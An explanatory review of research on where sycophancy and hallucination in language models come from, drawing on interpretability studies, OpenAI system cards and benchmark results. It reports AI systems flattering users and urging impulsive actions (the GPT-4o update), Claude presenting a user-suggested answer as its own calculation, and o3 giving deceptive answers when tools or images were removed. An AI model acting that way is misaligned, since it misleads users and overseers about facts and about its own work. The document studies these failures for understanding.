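At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. To find a direction for sycophancy, a researcher collects replies that agree with a mistaken user and replies that correct one, then records the activations at one layer for both groups. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

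v = (average activation with the behaviour) − (average activation without it).

Suppose a model used only two numbers per token, and the averages were (3, 1) for sycophantic replies and (1, 1) for the others. The direction would be the difference between them, (2, 0). The researcher can then score a new reply by how far its activations lie along that direction.

A high score doesn't show that the model uses the direction. Sycophantic replies may also be warmer than corrections, for example, and the direction may track warmth. To test whether it affects behaviour, the researcher changes the activations h while the model is writing, which is called steering:

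h_new = h + αv.

A positive α adds the direction and a negative α subtracts it. If adding the direction makes the model more sycophantic and subtracting it makes the model less so, while random directions of the same size have little effect, then the direction can influence sycophancy, but it may not be the usual cause. For example, adding a direction for the word "yes" would make a model agree more often, even if its ordinary sycophancy arose in some other way.

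### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Many hallucinations concern people or works the model has stored no information about. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of this in the activations of Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

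They used sparse autoencoders instead of subtracting averages. These are separate networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a few directions in a large collection. Across all four kinds of name, some directions were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. One direction was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The directions for unknown names were also active more often on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff, so the same signal may help a model recognise that a subject is too recent.

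The autoencoders came from base models, but the directions also affected the chat versions. Adding the unknown-name direction made the two-billion-parameter chat model decline almost every question about unknown names. Removing that direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it otherwise declined to discuss.

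The removal test is the best evidence that the chat model ordinarily uses this signal when it declines to answer. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that pre-training produced the signal and chat training connected it to refusals. Google's tuning data for Gemma 2 did include examples of refusals.

The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The steering was also strong, with added directions about twice as large as the activations. Adding the unknown-name direction also reduced the name's influence on later layers, so some of the extra refusals may have occurred because steering interfered with recall.

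### Declining by default

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers traced how the model's active features influence one another and the next word. They found that Claude declines to answer by default and answers only when something inhibits this refusal. According to the researchers in VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, features that respond to familiar subjects inhibit it.

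Hallucination can occur when Claude recognises a name but doesn't know the fact requested. In the Norvale example, Ana Reyes's name might be familiar enough to switch off the refusal, even though the model never learned her date of birth. A completely unfamiliar name would leave the refusal in place, so this mechanism would make hallucination especially likely for partly familiar subjects.

The study examined a finished assistant, so it can't show when the default refusal developed. It probably came from post-training, because base models haven't been trained to decline questions as an assistant. Together with the Gemma results, this suggests that models learn to recognise names in pre-training, then learn in post-training to use that ability to avoid some made-up answers. If so, a hallucination about a familiar name is an error that post-training failed to remove.

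### Signals of error that do not prevent it

A model may have a useful internal signal of uncertainty and still answer. In the chat version of an earlier model, Gemma 2B, Ferrando and colleagues found a direction that was active on phrases such as "remains under investigation". When they compared wrong answers with right ones in pairs, the direction was more active before the wrong answer about 73% of the time. The researchers excluded refusals from this test, so the model had attempted every question in it.

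Some errors may leave no such signal. *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (2025) points out that a model can reach a false answer through a spurious association. The training objective that produces correct recall also produces these associations, so the two may look alike inside the model.

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a possible link between hallucination and sycophancy. They studied six models' neurons, the individual units in a model's layers. Using fewer than 0.1% of the neurons, they could predict whether an answer to a new trivia question was a hallucination with 70–84% accuracy, compared with 56–68% for the same number of random neurons. On questions about invented things, accuracy varied much more, from 43% for Llama 3.1 8B to 97% for Llama 3.3 70B.

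The researchers then multiplied the activations of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, give up correct answers when a user objected, and follow harmful instructions. This suggests that some hallucinations come from a broader tendency to comply with the user. These behaviors did not always increase steadily with the factor, possibly because tripling the activations pushed the models into states they would not normally reach.

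The neurons found in the tuned models also predicted hallucinations in the corresponding base models, so Gao, Chen and colleagues trace the neurons to pre-training. But this doesn't show that the neurons cause the base models' hallucinations, or that they already make those models sycophantic.

### Working backwards from a user's answer

Anthropic's study of Claude also traced one case of sycophancy. The researchers gave Claude a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23423 by 5, and said the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude could not calculate that cosine directly. It divided 4 by 5 internally and presented the result, 0.8, as though it had calculated the cosine.

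Weakening the features involved in the division made an answer of 0.8 less likely. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Claude changed its reasoning to reach the new one. The experiment shows how a suggestion can shape an apparently independent calculation, but not why Claude used the suggestion, because the method could not trace what made the model attend to it.

### Misleading cues in base and chat models

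*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether sycophancy and similar biases begin in pre-training. It compares the base and chat versions of five models on multiple-choice questions with seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggested answer, an irrelevant fact, worked examples with wrong answers, and a fabricated earlier answer from the assistant.

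For each cue, they took a model's average activations when it followed the cue and subtracted its average activations when it resisted. The resulting directions also worked on sets of questions not used to find them. Given one question on which a chat model had followed the cue and one on which it had resisted, the directions could be used to tell which was which 69–82% of the time on average. Subtracting the directions, at a strength that preserved at least 90% of the answers on which the model had resisted, corrected 7–20% of the errors the cues had caused. Subtracting random directions corrected fewer than 5%, so the directions found for the cues do affect the answers.

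Four of the five base models rarely followed the cues. Gupta and colleagues compare raw counts of flipped answers, which makes the difference look larger than it is, because the base models had fewer answers to flip. The table shows flips as a share of usable cases, in which a model was right without the cue and then either kept its answer or switched to the one the cue favoured.

| Model | Base version flipped | Chat version flipped |
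|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 of 3,173 (0.3%) | 5,953 of 12,686 (47%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 of 3,987 (1.6%) | 5,222 of 16,458 (32%) |
| Mistral 7B | 95 of 1,437 (6.6%) | 5,626 of 11,290 (50%) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 of 3,707 (7.6%) | 7,146 of 11,046 (65%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 of 10,248 (54%) | 3,677 of 15,583 (24%) |

Qwen2.5 shows the opposite pattern. Its developers used earlier Qwen chat models to generate some of its pre-training data. This data may have passed on a chat model's habits, but Gupta and colleagues could not test this.

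Most of the base models flipped too rarely to yield a direction of their own. The researchers therefore gave each base model the prompts on which its chat version had flipped or resisted, and checked whether the base model's activations distinguished the two groups. They repeated the test without the cues because the groups might differ in difficulty.

On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the cues improved the average score by only 0.01–0.09 in the four base models that rarely flipped. The improvement was 0.17 when the cue was a user's suggested answer. Gupta and colleagues conclude that post-training largely shapes susceptibility to cues, although base models register an explicit suggestion.

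In OLMo 2, most of the change came during instruction tuning, before any preference training. That stage raised the flip rate from 5.3% to 57.7% and produced directions already close to those in the released model. This result comes from one model's training history, but if it holds more widely, preference training is not needed to create this form of sycophancy.

### Why another study found movement in base models

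Yao and colleagues tested four of the same five base models and found that all four moved towards a suggested answer, and changed their answers more often than the released versions did. The two studies used similar suggestions, so their results probably differ because they obtained answers from the base models in different ways.

Gupta and colleagues gave the base models prompts built for chat models. On MMLU questions with a suggested answer, the Llama 3.1 base model produced 159 usable cases, compared with 971 for the chat version. Yet Yao and colleagues found that the two models had similar accuracy on MMLU, at 64% and 67%, so the base model was probably not answering normally in the Gupta study.

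On one small set of questions, the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo base models each had exactly 81 usable cases and no flips. This would happen if each model answered every question with the same letter, whatever the cue.

A chat template alone is unlikely to explain the problem, because Yao and colleagues found that base models still followed suggestions when given one. But Yao and colleagues also began the reply with "Answer:" and compared only the letters offered as answers. Gupta and colleagues compared 16 letters at the end of the prompt. If a base model was about to continue with ordinary text there, it might have had no meaningful preference among those letters.

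The low flip rates therefore probably understate how readily base models follow suggestions. The weak signals in their activations are also less informative, since a model may represent a cue only weakly at a point where it isn't choosing an answer. This doesn't affect the evidence from the chat models or the finding that an explicit suggestion leaves a trace in base models, which agrees with Yao and colleagues.

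### A sycophancy direction early in pre-training

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, found a usable sycophancy direction after 0.22% of Olmo 3 7B's pre-training, or about 13 billion tokens. They also traced directions for evil, rude and humorous behaviour.

The researchers adapted the method to base models by having them continue descriptions of a character called Alex. One description gave Alex a compulsion to please people, and another made him intellectually honest. After each description, the model continued a sentence about Alex, such as one in which he is asked whether a friend's business idea is brilliant. GPT-4.1-mini scored the continuations, and the researchers kept those that were coherent and showed the intended trait. They computed the direction as the difference between the average activations for the two versions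 of Alex.

Directions from base checkpoints also made the finished assistant more sycophantic. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training inherits these traits from pre-training and adjusts how strongly the model expresses them. They found broadly similar results in Apertus 8B, whose earliest available checkpoint came after 1.4% of pre-training. Sycophancy directions may form even earlier, since the method works only once a model can write coherent text.

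The directions changed during pre-training. For the four traits, the earliest directions had a cosine similarity of roughly 0.3 with those at the end of pre-training, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. In a further test on the evil trait, three ways of prompting the model gave directions with similarities below 0.5, yet all three could steer it. A trait may therefore have several directions that can steer the model.

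This result is compatible with Gupta and colleagues' findings because their direction tracks whether the model itself followed or resisted a cue, while Moskvoretskii and colleagues' direction separates text about a people-pleaser from text about an honest person. Pre-training data contains many flatterers, so a base model can learn to write such characters without flattering users itself.

How strongly steering affects a model also doesn't show how sycophantic the model is. In Olmo 3, adding the sycophancy direction had less effect after DPO than before it, but Blank and colleagues found that the model's rate of giving in to objections more than doubled at that stage.

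Activations can nevertheless reveal something that behaviour does not. Huang and Cai used them to help predict which questions a released model would yield on under pressure. After they accounted for answers given without pressure, adding activations from base models or from other models trained from the same base removed up to 26% of the remaining error. The best predictor was still the released model's own checkpoint from just before its final stage of training.

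### Predicting the effects of training data

The character directions build on persona vectors, a method that Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced with Anthropic in 2025. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the method starts from a plain description of a trait and extracts its direction automatically. Developers can then monitor the trait or subtract the direction to suppress it. The original work covered both sycophancy and hallucination, meaning a tendency to make up facts.

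Chen and colleagues also used the directions to predict the effects of fine-tuning. Before training, they measured how far the example answers lay along a direction compared with the model's own answers to the same prompts. A larger difference predicted a larger shift towards the trait. This links training data to a change in behaviour, but it doesn't show at which stage the trait first appeared.

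A developer could use such scores to find harmful examples, but would need to check the scores by training without those examples. High scores can be misleading. For example, when Yang and colleagues scored Olmo 3's data, mathematics problems scored highest.

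## Evidence from deployed assistants

Outsiders don't have checkpoints from the leading commercial assistants, so they learn about these assistants from developers' accounts of particular incidents, system cards (the reports on testing and safety that accompany new models) and companies that test finished products.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used every week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated assistant flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In response, staff changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

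When OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning, the reward combines several signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies, along with changes related to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* had given a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

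OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. Its automated tests gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

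The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this flaw because OpenAI judged the results partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new training reward used the same ratings. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, it raises the reward during training and also improves the test result.

### How much the GPT-4o case shows

OpenAI's GPT-4o update is the best public case of training on approval making a major commercial assistant more sycophantic. The behaviour appeared with the update, and OpenAI dealt with it by restoring the old version, so a change in what users were asking is unlikely to explain it. Pre-training is also an unlikely cause, because OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o involve new post-training. The company's explanation fits the theory that training increases agreement when the reward favours it.

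The case can't isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings because OpenAI introduced the new reward, the memory changes and the newer data together and rolled them all back at once. OpenAI wrote only that user feedback was "likely amplifying" the shift. Its two statements include no measurement of sycophancy before and after the update, and no result for a version trained without the ratings, a comparison only OpenAI could run. The account also comes from the company that made the mistake and chose what to disclose.

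The case also does not show where GPT-4o's sycophancy began. If the primary reward had been restraining sycophancy, the model already had a tendency toward it, which could have come from pre-training, instruction tuning or earlier rounds of feedback. Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy in three open models was present before preference training.

### Rewarding less sycophantic answers

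OpenAI later tried to train sycophancy out of its models. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company scored the sycophancy of replies to realistic conversations and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, where lower scores are better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast gpt-5-main scored 0.052, and the slower gpt-5-thinking scored 0.040. In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies were less common from gpt-5-main than from GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

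These results suggest that post-training can greatly reduce sycophancy in a large commercial assistant. They are weaker evidence that the new reward caused the reduction, because GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways and OpenAI gives no result for GPT-5 without that reward. OpenAI also doesn't say whether it used the same scoring method for the reward and the tests. If it did, some of the improvement could come from the model learning to score well on that method without becoming less sycophantic. The published figures give only the relative fall, not how often either model flattered its users.

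More recent OpenAI system cards contain less evidence on this point. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes teaching the model to apply its behaviour rules to many realistic situations, and mentions improvements ranging from the pre-training data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. The card has a separate section on hallucinations, but no heading in its safety, health and alignment sections mentions sycophancy. The nearest test uses simulated users to measure whether the assistant encourages emotional reliance, not whether it would, for example, praise a bad business plan. GPT-6 Astra did better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

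Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models, measures sycophancy together with other traits in AA-PersonalityBench, its benchmark of communication style. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* shows that one of the benchmark's eight indexes covers being truthful, acknowledging uncertainty and not being sycophantic. A model could improve its score by admitting uncertainty more often while flattering users as much as before. The index is also a percentile rank among the models tested, so a high score doesn't mean that sycophancy is rare.

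### More hallucination in o3 and o4-mini

In April 2025, OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which hallucinated more than the older o1 on PersonQA, the company's internal test of questions about people. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more* gives a hallucination rate of 48% for o4-mini, three times o1's rate. The rate for o3 was about twice o1's.

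OpenAI expected a poor result from o4-mini because smaller models store fewer facts. In the system card, OpenAI noted that o3 made more claims overall, and therefore more correct claims and more false ones. The company added that it did not yet understand the cause.

One would expect a reward that gives no credit for abstaining to make a model more willing to answer. But the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning caused the rise, since OpenAI had also used it to train o1 to reason. The models could differ in their data, size and rewards.

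The rise did not continue in GPT-5. The system card includes results on SimpleQA without web access, from which the share of questions not attempted can be calculated:

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54 | 46 | 0 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55 | 40 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 52 | 4 |
| gpt-5-main | 46 | 47 | 7 |

The improvement was much larger in long answers. When OpenAI asked for biographies and detailed explanations, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, with or without web browsing. Part of the difference may be that a model can leave doubtful details out of a biography, while answering a SimpleQA question requires one particular fact.

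On typical ChatGPT prompts, with browsing on, the share of claims containing an error was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, and 26% lower for gpt-5-main than for GPT-4o. A language model with web access graded the claims. It agreed with human graders on 75% of them, and when the two disagreed, OpenAI's staff judged that the language model was usually right.

OpenAI describes its training against hallucination only in general terms, saying that it taught the models to browse effectively and to make fewer errors when they rely on stored knowledge. It describes its training on impossible tasks in more detail. The company disabled tools or removed images that a task required, then rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting that it could not do the task. In tests with missing images, 9% of gpt-5-thinking's answers were deceptive, compared with 87% of o3's. With broken browsing tools, the rates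 were 11% and 61%.

On the broader AbstentionBench, gpt-5-thinking scored 0.53 for recognising questions it should decline, compared with 0.44 for o3. The largest gains therefore came on tests that closely resemble the training tasks, and the habit of admitting failure seems to have carried over only partly to other questions.

Later updates do not always reduce errors. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* lists a SimpleQA error rate of 49% for an August 2025 version of GPT-5 and 52% for an October version. Accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, though both changes are small and could be due to chance.

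### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a test of factual recall called AA-Omniscience. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a language model used academic and industry sources to write the original version's 6,000 questions in six domains. In October 2026 the company introduced version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy.

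Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. The test also has a net score, which adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each error.

At its highest effort setting, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, so it must get about 12% wrong. That leaves 9% that it answers partially or declines. Its hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57%. The table compares it with two invented models that answer far fewer questions correctly.

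| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 |
| Invented cautious model | 20 | 3 | 77 | 4% | 17 |
| Invented model that always guesses | 20 | 80 | 0 | 100% | −60 |

Excluding partial answers, about 13% of Fable's answers are wrong (12 of 91), and the same is true of the cautious model (3 of 23). A user can therefore trust an answer from either model equally, although Fable's hallucination rate is 57% and the cautious model's is 4%. The rates differ because Fable attempts most of the questions it can't answer correctly, while the cautious model declines nearly all of the ones it can't.

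A model can therefore easily achieve a low rate without knowing much. In September 2026, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis gives the rates for OpenAI's two newest models in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Its October article on Gemini 4 Carbon gives them for Claude Opus 5.5 and for Carbon at high effort.

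| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

Gemini 4 Carbon is one of the most capable models available and has a guessing rate of only 4%, so a strong model doesn't have to guess often. In early 2026, *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* put the rate for Google's earlier Gemini 3 Pro at 88%. The questions have changed since then, but dropping the easy ones is unlikely to explain such a large fall. These scores can't show which part of training Google changed. Post-training is a plausible candidate, because rewards that favour abstention can produce a fall of this kind in smaller models.

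The two results for Gemini 4 Carbon also show that training isn't the only influence. Carbon's rate was nearly three times as high at the higher effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers without changing its parameters.

OpenAI's models have improved too. On the older questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four percentage points. The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from the newer questions, so it doesn't show that the models have gone back to guessing more.

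When the test appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked models by the net score, which penalizes guessing. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of 40 models scored above zero, with Gemini 3 Pro highest at 13. Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 67 on harder questions. Kalai and colleagues predicted that models would guess less if prominent tests stopped rewarding it. The rise in scores is consistent with that prediction but supports it only weakly, because models also know far more than they did a year ago, which raises the score even if they guess as readily as before.

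### Different figures for the same model

A hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing the test and formula used to produce it. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its blog post initially reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI changed this figure to 2% later that day and lowered the figure for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI told Fortune that, after its fixes, the numbers were its best estimate of how the available models perform. The changes also made Astra look better relative to its predecessor, from hallucinating about a third as often to about a fifth as often.

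Artificial Analysis measured 51% and 92% for models with the same names. Much of the gap must come from what each company counts. Artificial Analysis excludes correct answers from its calculation and asks specialised questions that many models can't answer. By its formula, o3's 46% error rate on SimpleQA would become 100%, because o3 attempted every question and so every response that wasn't correct was an error.

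OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update for ChatGPT, reports results on three demanding sets of prompts: fact-heavy ordinary conversations, conversations in which users had reported an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. On all three, GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rate was roughly 60% lower than that of the previous ChatGPT model, GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI warns that the absolute rates do not represent everyday use.

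The GPT-6 Astra system card reports only on conversations in which users had reported errors. OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer errors in them than GPT-5.6 Sol and was much less likely to repeat the error the user had reported. This selection somewhat favours a new model, because the test consists of questions on which earlier models failed. A new model that is equally unreliable but fails on different questions could look better than they do.

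Comparisons between system cards are also unreliable because OpenAI keeps updating released models, so a newer card may report results for a later version of an old model than the original card did.

### System prompts, memory and search

A product combines a model with software that also affects what the user reads. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows that a system prompt can matter. The company said it changed the prompt on Sunday night to mitigate much of the harm before the rollback. In the GPT-5 system card, however, OpenAI wrote that system prompts have a more limited effect than changes in post-training.

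The size of the effect depends on the instructions. Changing only the instructions produced large differences between Naveed and Fain's versions of GPT-5.4-mini, so an outsider who sees an assistant suddenly become more flattering can't tell whether its developer retrained the model or edited its instructions.

System prompts also make a developer's test results differ from what users experience. In one test for the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI gave models a task that required a web search when the search tool was unavailable, and checked whether they admitted this in their final message. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions it uses in its own products to prevent such deception, so both models may do better in ChatGPT.

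While investigating the GPT-4o update, OpenAI saw that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general. One likely reason is that stored notes may include the user's opinions, so the model can defer to an opinion that the user hasn't mentioned in the current conversation. A tester with a new account would miss this because the assistant would have no notes to draw on.

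Users may not know which model answered them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, ChatGPT used a router, a program that sent each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as when users switched models and which responses they preferred. Users who reached their usage limit got smaller versions of the models. These models differ in how often they decline to answer, so the same question could produce a false answer for one user and "I don't know" for another.

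Search hides the knowledge cutoff in a similar way. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists a knowledge cutoff of April 2026, about five months before the model's release. When OpenAI published the GPT-5 system card, ChatGPT had browsing on by default, but many requests from other companies' software did not use it. A correct answer about an election in June 2026 may therefore come from a search rather than from training.
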